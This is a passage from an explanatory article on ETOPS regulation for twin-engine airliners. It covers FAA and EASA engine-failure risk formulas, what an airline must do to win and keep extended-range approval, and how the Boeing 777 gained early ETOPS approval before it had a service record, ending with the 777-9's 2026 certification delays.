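The 800 miles is an average, two-thirds of the 1,200-mile maximum that a twin could cover in three hours at 400 knots. Otherwise, the index is essentially the previous formula with miles instead of hours and without the constant terms.

At a rate of 0.01, the squared term falls to a quarter of its former value, so the footprint can be four times as large for the same index. An airline could keep the index at 1,760 by flying the same 5,500-mile route with an average diversion distance of 3,200 nautical miles, or an 11,000-mile route with an average of 1,600.

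The number 1,760 is meaningful only in comparison with another index. It doesn't give the chance of an accident, so it can't show whether 180 minutes at a shutdown rate of 0.02 was safe enough. The FAA didn't use it to decide what chance would be acceptable, either. The agency started from the premise that ETOPS had an excellent safety record and looked for changes that would preserve it.

The FAA backed up the calculation with a more intuitive argument. At a rate of 0.01, a typical airliner would have two engine shutdowns in its entire life, and the agency thought it unreasonable to expect both on the same flight. Two shutdowns at that rate imply 200,000 engine-hours, or 100,000 hours of flying for a twin. If the airplane spent all of that time 330 minutes from an airport, the formula gives a lifetime chance of about 1 in 9,000 that it would lose both engines independently during one diversion.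 That is low for a single airplane, but it would matter across a fleet of thousands if they really flew that way.

The industry and government working group behind the proposal compared several risk formulas. Under all of them, a shutdown rate of about 0.01 allowed diversion times that were "for all practical purposes" unrestricted. The FAA therefore required 0.01 for every limit above 180 minutes. Under the 2007 rule, how far beyond 180 minutes an airplane can go depends on its most time-limited system, such as cargo fire suppression. The agency still wanted twins to stay within 180 minutes where possible, because a longer diversion leaves more time for something else to go wrong.

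### The European formula

In its guidance, EASA puts the rate of fatal accidents from all causes in modern jets at about 0.3 per million flying hours and uses that rate as the target for ETOPS flights with limits up to 180 minutes. It allots one hundredth of this, or 0.3 per 100 million hours, to the complete loss of thrust from independent causes. To turn this target into shutdown rates, EASA uses a formula that ICAO developed in early 1984, probably one of the two models that Simpson and Ausrotas thought lacked rigor.

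On an eight-hour flight with a rate of 0.02 and a 180-minute limit, the simple calculation gives 0.24 per 100 million hours, just inside the European target. At 0.05 and 120 minutes, it gives 1 per 100 million hours, more than three times the target. EASA applies its target to the rate expected after the manufacturer's corrective actions, so a fleet with a higher rate could still qualify if those actions would bring it down to 0.02.

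For limits beyond 180 minutes, EASA tightened the target to 1 in a billion per flying hour, the level that aviation engineers call "extremely improbable". It explained that the older target reflected higher shutdown rates than those of modern engines. Its formula for the longer limits is

*p* = [2 × *Cr* × (*T* − *t*) × *Mr* × *t*] ÷ *T*,

where *p* is the chance per flying hour of losing both engines independently, *T* is the length of the flight in hours and *t* is the length of the diversion. *Cr* is the shutdown rate in cruise, and *Mr* is the rate at maximum continuous power, the setting that the formula assumes for the surviving engine. Manufacturers' data suggested that engines shut down at half their overall rate in cruise and at twice their overall rate at maximum continuous power.

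EASA works through an example of a 20-hour flight that loses an engine halfway, using an overall shutdown rate of 0.01. The chance that one of the two engines stops in the first 10 hours is 2 × 0.000005 × 10, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that the other stops in the next 10 hours is 0.00002 × 10, or 1 in 5,000. Multiplying the two chances and dividing by 20 hours gives exactly 1 in a billion per hour.

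The adjustments for engine power cancel out, since half the overall rate times twice the overall rate is the overall rate squared. This leaves the simple formula, except that it now gives the risk per hour instead of per flight and counts the first failure only during the part of the flight before the diversion. For a flight of fixed length, the risk per hour is highest when the diversion takes half the total time, so EASA's example is the worst case for a 20-hour flight.

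European regulators used this approach to draw a curve of permitted shutdown rates. According to the FAA, the curve fell from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. The formula also gives 0.014 if the flight lasts 20 hours. The curve permits a higher rate when a manufacturer asks for a shorter limit, whereas the FAA's flat 0.01 saves regulators from reassessing the engines each time the manufacturer wants a longer one.

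### What a third or fourth engine is worth

The working group also calculated what engine shutdown rate would make a larger airplane match a twin with a rate of 0.01. It assumed that a three- or four-engine airplane would be lost if three engines failed, although crews have landed four-engine airplanes with only one engine working. The FAA reported in 2003 that, on this assumption, the equivalent rate is about 0.2 for a three-engine airplane and 0.1 for a four-engine one. The four-engine airplane needs more reliable engines because there are more combinations of three engines that could fail.

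The three-engine airplane could therefore have engines that stop 20 times as often as the twin's. The piston engine of 1952, at 0.25, nearly meets that standard. But a three-engine airplane with a rate of 0.2 per engine would have a shutdown on about one eight-hour flight in 200, compared with one in 6,250 for the twin. Its crews would have to handle far more emergencies, even though its risk of losing all useful thrust would be the same as the twin's.

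Jet engines on these airplanes already have shutdown rates well below 0.2 or 0.1. The FAA set no maximum shutdown rates for approving three- and four-engine designs, partly because it worried that such high limits would encourage a lower standard than manufacturers already met.

### What the models assume

In the data behind the European formula, an engine at maximum continuous power shuts down at about four times its cruise rate, and the surviving engine on a twin has to work harder during a diversion. The simple formula and the Exposure Index nevertheless treat every hour of engine running as equally risky. Using the overall rate for both engines gives a reasonable result only because the lower risk before the first failure happens to offset the higher risk after it.

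Using one rate for a whole fleet also hides differences between airplanes. Suppose half the airplanes have an engine shutdown rate of 0.01 and the other half, perhaps because of worse maintenance, have a rate of 0.03. The average, 0.02, meets the 180-minute standard. But the risk depends on the square of the rate, so the fleet's risk is 25% higher than the average rate implies, and the worse half accounts for nine-tenths of it.

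The assumption of independence matters much more. At a rate of 0.02, if one first shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, these shared causes would add 32 double failures per 100 million eight-hour flights, about 17 times the number from independent failures. The FAA acknowledged in 2003 that its model covered only independent failures, and that shared causes, failures that trigger others, and running out of fuel remained the biggest threat to long flights.

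## What must an airline do to get and keep approval?

Many of the FAA's requirements for airlines address dangers that the shutdown-rate model leaves out, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on both engines or a diverting airplane running out of fuel. Consider, for example, an imaginary American airline that has flown ten twins on domestic routes for three years and now wants to fly them from San Francisco to Honolulu. The airplane-engine combination already has type design approval for 180 minutes, so the airline needs only operational approval.

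The route is about 2,080 nautical miles long, with no airport on the way. Halfway across, the airplane is 1,040 nautical miles from either end, or 156 minutes at 400 knots on one engine. A 120-minute limit is too short, so the airline needs approval for 180 minutes.

### Two years, or six months

Advisory Circular 120-42B, the FAA's 2008 guidance for airlines, describes two ways to apply for approval. The *in-service method* keeps the steps of the 1988 circular. For 75-minute approval, an airline needs little or no experience with the airplane-engine combination. For 120 minutes, it normally needs 12 consecutive months of flying that combination, and for 180 minutes, another 12 months of flying it under a 120-minute limit. The FAA can shorten these periods, for example if the airline has long experience with a related engine on another airplane. It can lengthen them if the airplanes have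 made unusually few takeoffs or have not yet been through heavy maintenance.

The imaginary airline already has its first 12 months, but it can't reach Hawaii under a 120-minute limit, so it would have to find another ocean route to practice on for the second 12. For airlines in this position, the FAA began to accept *simulated ETOPS*, in which an airline runs its procedures on ordinary routes as if they were ETOPS flights. Before a flight from San Francisco to Chicago, for example, mechanics would carry out the ETOPS checks, and the dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, would choose diversion airports and calculate the extra fuel. If someone forgot a step, the airplane would still have airports close by.

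The other method, *accelerated approval*, lets an airline start at 180 minutes without any experience with the airplane-engine combination. According to Boeing, the airline can do this from the day the airplane enters service. It must submit its plan six months before the first ETOPS flight, instead of 60 days under the in-service method. The FAA says most approvals since it introduced accelerated approval have used it.

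The airline has to prove its processes instead of relying on a year's record. For each process, it writes down the steps, assigns responsibilities, and decides how it will measure success and for how long. It can prove the process through documents and analysis, through simulated ETOPS, or on a different type of airplane. If the FAA finds that plan inadequate, it can require a demonstration in an airplane. The airline and the FAA also agree on "review gates", milestones at which they confirm that particular processes work. These normally begin six months before the first ETOPS flight and continue for at least six months after it.

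Even a brand-new airline can apply this way, but the FAA expects it to go through tougher checks and must be satisfied that it will perform like an experienced ETOPS airline from its first day.

Giving up the year's experience is probably a smaller loss than it seems. If the ten twins each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 60,000 engine-hours, and at a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours they would have about one shutdown. That is little evidence of whether this airline's engines are better or worse than average. The year is more useful as practice for the staff, and simulated flights can provide much of that practice, though they can't reproduce a year of real weather and faults over the Pacific.

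In its 2010 guidance, EASA offers the same two methods but asks for three months' notice under the in-service method. Its steps are also simpler, with one category for up to 90 minutes and another for 90 to 180. EASA normally expects at least 12 months' experience with the combination before it allows 180 minutes, but doesn't specify that the airline must spend those months flying at 120 minutes.

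### Catching faults before the ocean

The airline keeps its ordinary maintenance program and adds an ETOPS supplement, which Boeing divides into 14 parts. Most of these parts concern *ETOPS significant systems*, those whose failure could endanger an ETOPS flight or a diversion. They include the engines, generators and cargo fire suppression.

A mechanic carries out a pre-departure check, usually no more than two to four hours before an ETOPS flight. The mechanic reviews the maintenance records, inspects the airplane inside and out, and checks the oil in the engines and the APU. The FAA requires someone with ETOPS training to sign for the check. EASA allows a trained member of the flight crew to do it. If a flight turns back because a passenger is ill, the FAA may let it leave again without a second check, but not if a significant system needs repair.

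The FAA gives oil special attention because ETOPS airlines have had shutdowns and diversions after mechanics serviced it badly or missed an engine that was using too much. The airline has to track oil consumption continuously, including on domestic flights. Suppose an engine normally uses a quart every five hours, and a mechanic in San Francisco adds four quarts after 20 hours of flying. The average is normal, but if nobody recorded the oil level at earlier stops, the engine might have used one quart over the first 15 hours and three on the last flight. At that rate, it could run short of oil before reaching Honolulu.

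Engine-condition monitoring is meant to catch slower changes. The airline collects measurements such as exhaust temperature and rotor speed, and the FAA recommends analyzing them at least every five days. A worn engine runs hotter for the same thrust. It may be well within its limits in normal cruise but exceed them if it has to power the airplane alone for three hours, with its generator and ice protection under heavy load. The airline must therefore keep enough margin within those limits for a full diversion.

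An airline must test whether the auxiliary power unit (APU) starts in flight if the airplane depends on it for backup power but normally flies with it off. Crews try starting the APU near the end of a flight, after it has spent at least two hours in the cold. The FAA wants the airline to sample every airplane's APU, since repeated tests of the same few wouldn't show whether the others start reliably. If fewer than 95% of starts succeed over 12 months, the airline should look for a common cause.

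After mechanics repair a significant system, they must verify that the repair worked before the airplane enters the ETOPS part of a route. That part begins at the *entry point*, the first point more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport. A ground test is usually enough, but some APU repairs need a cold start in flight. The crew may do the cold start with passengers on board if they finish before the entry point.

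A flight from Honolulu reaches the entry point after about an hour, before the APU has spent two hours in the cold. The FAA lets crews on such flights take off with the APU running, switch it off two hours before they begin their descent, and then restart it. On a five-hour flight to San Francisco, they would switch it off about halfway across. The airplane would therefore fly part of the crossing before its APU had passed the cold-start test.

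The airline also has to control its parts, because airlines borrow parts from each other and send them out for overhaul. A part that fits may not be the version the CMP document requires. A central maintenance office oversees all of this work. After an engine shutdown or a failure of a significant system, the office must keep the airplane off ETOPS routes until mechanics correct the problem.

### The same mistake on both engines

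The second engine is a poor backup if a mechanic has made the same mistake on both. Regulators therefore restrict *dual maintenance*, meaning work on the same or substantially similar significant systems during one maintenance visit. Changing the oil filters on both engines counts as work on the same system, and replacing a generator on one engine and a hydraulic pump on the other counts as work on similar systems because both parts are engine-driven. The FAA's example of the danger, repeated in the Federal Register (2007), is a mechanic who forgets to install O-rings, the small seals that stop leaks, on several engines.

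The FAA's first version of the dual maintenance rule, from January 2007, was broader than the agency intended. Airlines would have needed a separate maintenance visit for each significant system. The corrected rule, published in the Federal Register a month later, bars dual maintenance only where poor work could make a significant system fail. It also allows dual maintenance when the airline can't avoid it, such as when a pilot reports a fault on one engine just as the other is due for scheduled work.

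In that case, the airline can assign a different technician to each engine, or let one technician work on both under the direct supervision of a second qualified person. Either way, a qualified person must test the work on the ground and carry out any flight test that the airline's verification program requires. If one technician works on both engines, the supervisor and the test are there to catch a repeated mistake. But a test may miss a fault that takes hours to develop, so separate technicians seem safer.

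Topping up fluids doesn't legally count as maintenance, so the ban doesn't cover it. The FAA still encourages airlines to have a different person add oil to each engine, though it recognizes that many airlines don't have enough staff at every airport. EASA requires procedures to prevent identical errors on similar systems but doesn't specify who may do the work.

### Choosing somewhere to land

Before each flight, the dispatcher names the *ETOPS alternates*, the adequate airports that the crew would use in a diversion. On this route, San Francisco and Honolulu can both serve. Each alternate needs a runway long enough for the conditions and a fire service of at least category 4 on ICAO's scale. Firefighters can come from a nearby town if they will be in place when the airplane lands.

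The weather forecast has to be better than the crew would need for an actual landing, because conditions may worsen after the airplane leaves. The dispatcher looks at the whole period from the earliest to the latest time that a diverting airplane could arrive. These are the minimums that the FAA recommends:

| Instrument approaches available | Forecast cloud ceiling | Forecast visibility |
|---|---|---|
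| One ordinary approach | Landing minimum plus 400 feet | Landing minimum plus 1 mile |
| Two, to different runways | Higher of the two minimums plus 200 feet | Higher of the two minimums plus ½ mile |
| Category II (for low cloud and fog) | 300 feet | ¾ mile |
| Category III (for thicker fog) | 200 feet | ½ mile |

If an airport has one approach that allows landing with a 200-foot ceiling and half a mile of visibility, the FAA lets a dispatcher list it as an ETOPS alternate only when the forecast is for at least 600 feet and a mile and a half. A second such approach lowers those minimums to 400 feet and one mile. For an ordinary precision approach, EASA adds 200 feet and 800 meters to the landing minimums, even if the airport has only one approach, but it extends the forecast period by an hour. It normally gives no credit for Category II or III equipment without specific approval.

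Once the flight has left, the alternates need only meet the normal landing minimums. The airline checks them again before the entry point, and if one has become unusable, the crew needs another within the diversion limit. If the weather deteriorates after the entry point, the FAA lets the captain decide whether to turn back, continue or head for a different alternate.

### Fuel for the worst point

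The airline must also plan for trouble at the worst point for fuel, usually the *equal-time point*, where flying to either of two alternates would take the same time in the forecast wind. Both the FAA and EASA require enough fuel to reach an alternate from there whether the plane loses cabin pressure, an engine, or both. A loss of pressure usually forces the crew down to about 10,000 feet, where people can breathe without extra oxygen but jets fly more slowly and burn more fuel per mile in the thicker air.

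In this example of the combined case, the airplane flies at 350 knots at 10,000 feet on one engine and burns 5 tonnes of fuel an hour. With a 50-knot headwind toward Honolulu, its ground speed would be 300 knots if it continued and 400 if it turned back. The equal-time point is therefore 1,189 nautical miles from San Francisco and 891 from Honolulu, or 2.97 hours from either airport. The fuel figures below are invented, but the steps follow the rules.

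| What the fuel is for | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Flying 2.97 hours to an alternate | 14.9 |
| A headwind 5% stronger than forecast | 0.1 |
| Ice on the airplane, or running the ice protection | 0.7 |
| Circling for 15 minutes at 1,500 feet, then an approach and landing | 1.3 |
| Total needed at the equal-time point | 17.0 |

If the ordinary flight plan would leave 15 tonnes of fuel in the tanks at that point, the airline must load enough extra to have 17 tonnes there. It also adds fuel for the APU if the airplane needs the APU for power. It adds another 5% unless it monitors how much more fuel its airplanes burn as they age. The dispatcher repeats the calculation for the other two cases and plans for whichever of the three needs the most fuel.

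The diversion in this example takes 178 minutes, although the airplane is never more than 156 minutes from an airport by the still-air measure used for the limit. The fuel calculation accounts for the wind and the lower altitude, so it corrects for much of what the still-air measure leaves out. It also does not assume that failures are independent. A bursting engine could puncture the cabin, which is close to the case Helms worried about in 1983.

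### The validation flight

When the airline's programs are ready, the local FAA office sends the application and its recommendations to FAA headquarters in Washington. If headquarters agrees, the airline flies one or more validation flights on the proposed route while FAA staff watch. The FAA sets the number of flights based on the airline's experience and may require an actual diversion.

The airline also has to show that its crews can handle the complete loss of thrust from one engine together with the loss of normal electrical power, or a worse condition. They can do this in a simulator before the validation flight, with the FAA watching. The FAA can then temporarily permit the airline to carry passengers on that flight. This only partly answers Simpson and Ausrotas's complaint about untried diversions, because the crew may have practiced the emergency only in a simulator. In Europe, the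 authority can choose whether to require a validation flight, according to EASA.

After a successful flight, the FAA amends the airline's operations specifications. These list the area and airports the airline may use, the CMP standard, and each approved airplane by registration and serial number.

### Reports and evidence

To keep its approval, the airline must report certain events to its local FAA office within 96 hours, even if they happened on a domestic flight. These include engine shutdowns, control problems, unexpected changes in thrust, loss of fuel, failures of significant systems, and any diversions those failures cause. The airline then investigates the cause and submits its findings. Airlines customarily send a monthly reliability report as well. EASA allows only 72 hours for reporting events and wants the manufacturer told too.

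The airline should also get its local FAA office to accept any substantial change to its ETOPS procedures or training before making it. The FAA lets the airline and the office negotiate what counts as "substantial," so a new ETOPS airline may have to submit changes that an experienced one can make without asking.

An inspector could check much of this by picking one past flight to Honolulu. The records should include a signed pre-departure check, the oil added to each engine, the alternates with their forecasts, and the fuel calculation. Other records should show that the people who signed had the right training and that the airplane met every item in the CMP document. If mechanics worked on both engines during one visit, the inspector would look for the second person's signature and the test results. The APU start tests should cover all ten airplanes in the fleet.

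Two shutdowns in a year of 60,000 engine-hours would give this airline a shutdown rate of 0.033 per 1,000 engine-hours, just above the level that triggers a review for a 180-minute operator. That can happen by chance in a fleet this small, so the inspector has to look at the causes. A bird strike and a faulty sensor might be bad luck. If both engines ran out of oil after the same mechanics serviced them, the inspector would have reason to examine every airplane those mechanics had worked on.

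## Can an aircraft be approved before it has a service record?

The imaginary airline could apply to start at 180 minutes because its airplanes already had type design approval. Until 1995, an airplane-engine combination normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of ordinary service to earn that approval. On 30 May 1995 the FAA granted it to the Boeing 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines, eight days before the airplane's first passenger flight. The 777 was the first airplane to receive this approval before entering service, according to Associated Press' *Boeing 777 Clears Key Hurdle*. Under this method, called *early ETOPS*, the manufacturer earns type design approval through analysis and testing before the airplane has a service record.

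### Why Boeing could not wait

Around 1990, airlines wanted to replace their three-engine wide-bodies and older 747s. McDonnell Douglas was offering the three-engine MD-11 and Airbus the four-engine A340, and both could cross the Pacific from the day of delivery. Boeing launched the 777 in October 1990 with only two engines, the most powerful yet designed for an airliner. It would burn less fuel than its rivals and have fewer engines to maintain. But as DeSantis points out, the 1988 rules would have kept an airplane with a range of 7,500 nautical miles largely on domestic routes at first.

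The wait would have been long because the FAA judges each airplane-engine combination separately, and airlines could order the 777 with engines from Pratt & Whitney, General Electric or Rolls-Royce. If Boeing delivered one 777 a month with a particular engine, and each airplane flew 3,000 hours a year, that fleet would take about 32 months to reach 250,000 engine-hours. An airline would then normally need another year at 120 minutes before it could fly at 180. Pratt & Whitney had already lost a Qantas order to General Electric because its PW4000 engine was about a year short of the hours it needed for ETOPS.

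Boeing began studying alternatives in 1988. In July 1989 Phil Condit, one of its executives, made it company policy that every new or derivative Boeing twin would be ready for 180-minute ETOPS flights when it entered service.

This seemed to contradict the "fix all problems" approach the FAA had used since 1985, because a new airplane has no past shutdowns to learn from. Tony Broderick, an FAA associate administrator, pointed out at a Boeing symposium in late 1989 that service experience had also shown the FAA whether an airline's mechanics, dispatchers and crews were ready for ETOPS. In 1990 he said he wouldn't sign a contract that made 180-minute approval "out of the box" a condition of the sale.

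The FAA had reason to be wary, because two engine makers had already proposed early ETOPS and both engines had performed worse than expected. One of the engines had a very low shutdown rate at first.

### The A320's two shutdowns

By April 1991 the FAA had accepted early ETOPS as a "viable concept" and sent draft criteria to Boeing, Pratt & Whitney and United Airlines, the first customer for the 777. The FAA based part of its case on the Airbus A320, the first completely new twin certified since ETOPS began.

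The A320 fleet with CFM56-5 engines had only two engine shutdowns in its first two years. But the first came when the engines had run for only about 7,000 hours in total, so after four months in service the shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the 180-minute standard of 0.02. That shutdown stayed in the 12-month average for a year, and the rate didn't fall below 0.02 until the sixteenth month. The FAA concluded that the engine had been reliable all along, even though the rate made it look as if it had needed more than a year of fixes.

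That was a reasonable reading, and it showed that an engine could be mature when it entered service, but not that anyone could predict which engines would be. The FAA picked out the A320 after it had done well, and the two disappointing engines were evidence against the FAA's case. Its better argument was that recent airplanes with good service records had also had few problems during certification. If that pattern held, engineers could learn something about reliability from the problems they found before delivery.

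### What the special conditions required

In June 1994 the FAA adopted *special conditions* for the 777, regulations that apply to one aircraft design. DeSantis describes five main elements.

The first was to design the propulsion system so that failures would not lead to an engine shutdown. The ordinary rules required only that a shutdown not endanger the flight, so designers had not always made preventing shutdowns a major goal. Boeing gave the 777 a shutdown "budget" and allotted a share to each component. A budget of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, for example, would allow 20 per million hours. If the oil pump's share were two of those 20 (an invented figure) and engineers expected it to cause three, the pump would need more work. Airlines also had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns. At a 1991 seminar, airline staff put the average cost of a shutdown at $850,000, more than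 a typical airliner's annual profit.

Under the second element, "lessons learned", Boeing had to design out the problems that had caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier airplanes. Some were as simple as the frayed wires, missing clamps and loose nuts that had stopped engines on earlier ETOPS aircraft. Early ETOPS therefore still relied on service experience, but from other aircraft. That experience helped least with parts that had no close predecessor. According to the FAA's 2007 account of the method, the manufacturer also had to consider how the longest flight and diversion would affect each system.

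The third element was testing to prove that these design features worked. One engine had to run for 3,000 cycles on the ground, and one airplane had to fly 1,000. A cycle represents one flight, from starting the engine to shutting it down. Boeing said in 1990 that 97% of propulsion problems appeared within the first 3,000 cycles. DeSantis writes that the engine test simulated a quarter of a million hours, but this can't be literally true, because each cycle would have to represent 83 hours. A more useful comparison is with the life of a single engine, which would take eight years to complete 3,000 cycles if it ran for 3,000 hours a year on eight-hour flights. Testing one engine this way could reveal wear common to every engine of the type, but it could easily miss a defect present in only one out of a hundred.

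The FAA also required Boeing to validate the maintenance procedures for systems whose failure could stop an engine or force a diversion. An engineer may write clear instructions for replacing a part but not realize that the part can be installed backwards until a mechanic tries the procedure.

The fourth element, "demonstrated reliability", required the engines and other systems to fail no more often during the flight tests than those of airplanes already approved for 180 minutes.

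The fifth was a system for tracking problems, which kept the "fix all problems" approach but started it before the first passenger flight. Boeing had to include a proven remedy in the design for every problem that could affect ETOPS safety before the FAA would approve the airplane. If a remedy required a major redesign, the FAA could delay approval or grant a limit shorter than 180 minutes. Once airlines began ETOPS flights, Boeing also had to report new problems promptly. According to the FAA, the tracking system stays in place through the early years of service so that engineers can correct a fault before it causes more shutdowns.

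### A thousand flights

The 777 first flew in June 1994. The Associated Press reported that the aircraft used for ETOPS testing made more than 1,000 flights between October and the following May, and that United's staff took part in the last 400 hours. Norris, an aviation journalist, reported that United's part was 90 simulated airline flights and ended on 3 May. These flights gave the FAA some evidence on Broderick's second concern, the airline itself, though 90 flights could involve only a small part of United's workforce.

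DeSantis reports that the whole 777 test program had by then made more than 1,600 flights totaling 3,000 hours, about twice as much as the 757 or 767 programs. Boeing had also built a $370 million laboratory to test the airplane's systems. Early ETOPS added nine months to certification, and FAA staff spent 120,000 hours on the 777, about three times as many as on any other airplane.

The testing found faults, though DeSantis does not list them. HeraldNet's *20 years after 777's first commercial flight, Boeing crafts a successor* quotes one recollection of the work: "you find stuff and you've got to fix it". Boeing then had to put each fix into the airplanes it was already building.

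The 777 also flew eight diversions of 180 minutes each on one engine. Those 24 hours equalled all the diversion time that 767s had accumulated in their first five years of ETOPS. Because long diversions are rare, the tests gave the FAA at least as much experience of them as years of service would have. But the crews knew each diversion was coming and began it with a healthy second engine. The flights showed that the airplane could complete a diversion but gave little information about how often it would need to divert.

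The testing could provide even less evidence about the shutdown rate. In 3,000 hours of flight, the 777s accumulated about 6,000 engine-hours, one-fortieth of the usual requirement. At a shutdown rate of 0.02, only about one such test program in eight would have any shutdowns, so a program without one would not have confirmed that the 777 met the target. The "demonstrated reliability" condition was probably more useful for minor faults, which happen often enough to compare with those on other airplanes.

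Approval of the 777 with one type of engine did not cover the other types. Flight International later reported that a Rolls-Royce-powered 777 had completed the first 500 cycles of its own ETOPS tests.

### Two hours in Europe, three in America

The European Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) limited early ETOPS approval to 120 minutes. DeSantis says 777s with Pratt & Whitney or Rolls-Royce engines could move to 180 minutes after 20,000 hours, and those with General Electric's GE90 after 50,000. Air & Space describes a one-year trial period, after which airlines could apply for 180. Both conditions may have applied, since EASA's later guidance combines a minimum number of hours with 12 months of service.

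DeSantis does not give the JAA's reasons, but the hours suggest what they may have been. The GE90 was not derived from an existing engine, so General Electric had less relevant failure history to learn from. A regulator relying partly on the "lessons learned" from older engines would reasonably want more experience with a new one.

Some American critics also thought testing was not enough. Richard Livingston, a former FAA official who led a passengers' association, said that no amount of testing could replace "real life, day-in and day-out use". Bob Reich, a United first officer on a committee of the pilots' union, called early ETOPS "a pure marketing ploy", but about two weeks later he wrote that the extra effort would make the 777 "a far better product". Both opinions could be right, since Boeing could have had a commercial motive for unusually thorough work. To satisfy its pilots, United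 voluntarily kept its 777s within 120 minutes of a diversion airport for the first few months.

The shorter European limit offered only modest protection against engines that were worse than expected. By the simple formula given earlier, moving from 180 minutes to 120 cuts the chance of losing both engines to unrelated causes by a third, but a shutdown rate of 0.05 instead of 0.02 would make that chance more than six times as high. The shorter limit did shorten every diversion, whatever the cause, and it gave engineers time to find early faults before airlines flew further out. The JAA couldn't have learned much about the shutdown rate itself, because even 50,000 engine-hours at the target rate would produce only about one shutdown.

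The JAA also conceded more than its reputation for caution suggests. It let a new airplane with no service record fly up to two hours from an airport, which the FAA's guidance had not normally allowed before the 777.

### What reached service anyway

By May 2007 the 777 fleet had made one million ETOPS flights and flown more than 14 million hours, according to Boeing (2007). Neither Boeing's announcement nor DeSantis's history gives separate early shutdown rates for the three engine types, so they don't show whether each met the target from the start. The FAA said in 2003 that ETOPS fleets consistently had shutdown rates at or below 0.01. This is encouraging, but it covers all aircraft types and comes eight years after the 777 entered service.

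Twins that met the target would still have had many engine shutdowns. Fourteen million flight hours on a twin is about 28 million engine-hours, which would mean about 560 shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, or about 280 at 0.01.

One of them caused United Airlines Flight 842 to divert to Hawaii in 2003. The engine that failed, a Pratt & Whitney PW4090, was a more powerful relative of the PW4084 that the FAA had approved in 1995. DeSantis's figure of 177 minutes on one engine may be too low. Learmount, an aviation journalist, reported that the airline put the time at just over three hours and the FAA at 190 to 193 minutes. By any of these figures, the crew flew on one engine for about as long as in each of the eight test diversions. Testing and analysis had not prevented the engine failure, but the airplane was able to fly on one engine for as long as the tests had shown it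 could.

Testing was a poorer substitute for service experience when faults depended on unusual combinations of conditions. In 2008, nearly 13 years after the 777 entered service, a British Airways 777 crashed just short of a runway at Heathrow after ice clogged part of its fuel system. New technology is also hard to judge from past problems. Boeing designed the 787 for ETOPS from the start, yet two serious battery failures in January 2013 led the FAA to ground it. DeSantis argues that regulators should apply ETOPS principles to novel technology in general, including the 787's lithium-ion batteries.

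### From special conditions to Appendix K

Boeing soon used the method again. In May 1998 the longer 777-300 received its type certificate (the basic approval of an airplane's design) and the FAA's 180-minute approval on the same day, which Boeing (1998) called a first for any manufacturer. For the 777-300ER, Boeing (2003) planned only about 220 hours of ETOPS flying. By then airlines had years of experience with the basic airplane, but the 777-300ER had a new version of the GE90 engine. General Electric ran one of these engines for 3,000 cycles, with more than twice the vibration allowed in production engines, according to GE (2003). Heavy vibration can expose weak brackets and pipes sooner than ordinary running.

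Manufacturers also kept using the older route. The Next-Generation Boeing 737 gained 120-minute approval in late 1998, less than a year after it entered service. By the time it gained 180-minute approval, its engines had logged more than 1.4 million hours, according to GE Aerospace's *CFM56-7-Powered Boeing 737 Receives 180-Minute ETOPS Approval*.

In 2007 the FAA made early ETOPS a permanent option in Appendix K, so it no longer needed to write special conditions for each new design. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the appendix keeps the main elements of the 777 program and makes several of them more specific:

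- **Past problems.** The manufacturer must examine relevant problems on its own earlier airplanes and, where it can reasonably get the information, on similar equipment used by other manufacturers.
- **Shutdown rate.** When the manufacturer relies on analysis, its design objective must meet the usual 180-minute standard even if it wants a shorter limit, or the stricter standard if it wants a longer one.
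- **Ground tests.** After the engine test, engineers take the whole propulsion system apart and inspect it. If the airplane needs its APU for ETOPS, they must run one for 3,000 cycles and take that apart too.
- **Flight tests.** Crews fly the longest flights and diversions for which the manufacturer wants approval, including at least two diversions at maximum continuous thrust on the same engine. They must also cope with the worst expected system failures. The airplane has to sit repeatedly in humid and bad weather before long flights at high altitude, which could reveal faults caused by moisture freezing.
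- **New technology.** The manufacturer must test any technology or substantially new manufacturing technique that it has not used before.

Appendix K does not set a minimum number of demonstration flights, so the FAA can ask for more flights from an all-new airplane than from a longer version of an existing one. For a modified airplane that already has ETOPS approval, the FAA can let the manufacturer limit its problem tracking to the new engine installation and the changed systems.

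Under a middle route, a manufacturer can skip most of the flight demonstration if the combination has at least 15,000 engine-hours in service, although it must still fly a shorter test of a diversion with failed systems. Five twins flying 3,000 hours a year would reach 15,000 engine-hours in six months. Like the European trial period, this is too little flying to measure a shutdown rate of 0.02, but it exposes the airplane to ordinary airline crews, mechanics and weather.

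### The 777X in late 2026

The latest version of the 777, the 777-9, shows how early ETOPS can delay an airplane. Boeing planned to have the plane, which uses a new General Electric engine called the GE9X, in service in 2020. By July 2026 its test fleet had flown about 1,700 flights and more than 4,800 hours, more than the first 777 test program had logged by May 1995. According to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), certification testing was only half complete and the FAA had not yet authorized the ETOPS tests.

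The immediate obstacle is an engine seal that has not proved durable enough. The German report *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* said in September that GE Aerospace had identified the cause and begun delivering improved seals in August. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, warned that some tests might slip into 2027. He later said he hoped to finish all the flight tests except ETOPS in 2026, according to One Mile at a Time's *Boeing 777X Deliveries Delayed Again, As Certification Issues Drag On Into 2027*.

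The remaining ETOPS tests cannot finish until the FAA approves the change to the seal, according to the Russian report of 8 November, *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026). In early ETOPS, tests replace a service record, so the tested engine has to match the one that airlines will fly. Under the older method, airlines might have discovered the worn seals while flying close to airports. Here the discovery instead delays Boeing and its customers, who have every reason to want the problem declared solved. The FAA's review of each remedy is the main check on that pressure.

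Boeing has told Lufthansa, the first customer for the 777-9, not to expect one in the first quarter of 2027. Lufthansa now hopes for the second quarter, though Boeing has not guaranteed it, and is keeping more of its old four-engine A340-300s in service. Singapore Airlines still expects its first 777-9 in 2027, according to Centre for Aviation's *Singapore Airlines confirms 777-9 delivery schedule remains unchanged* (2026).

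## What replaced the 180-minute ceiling?

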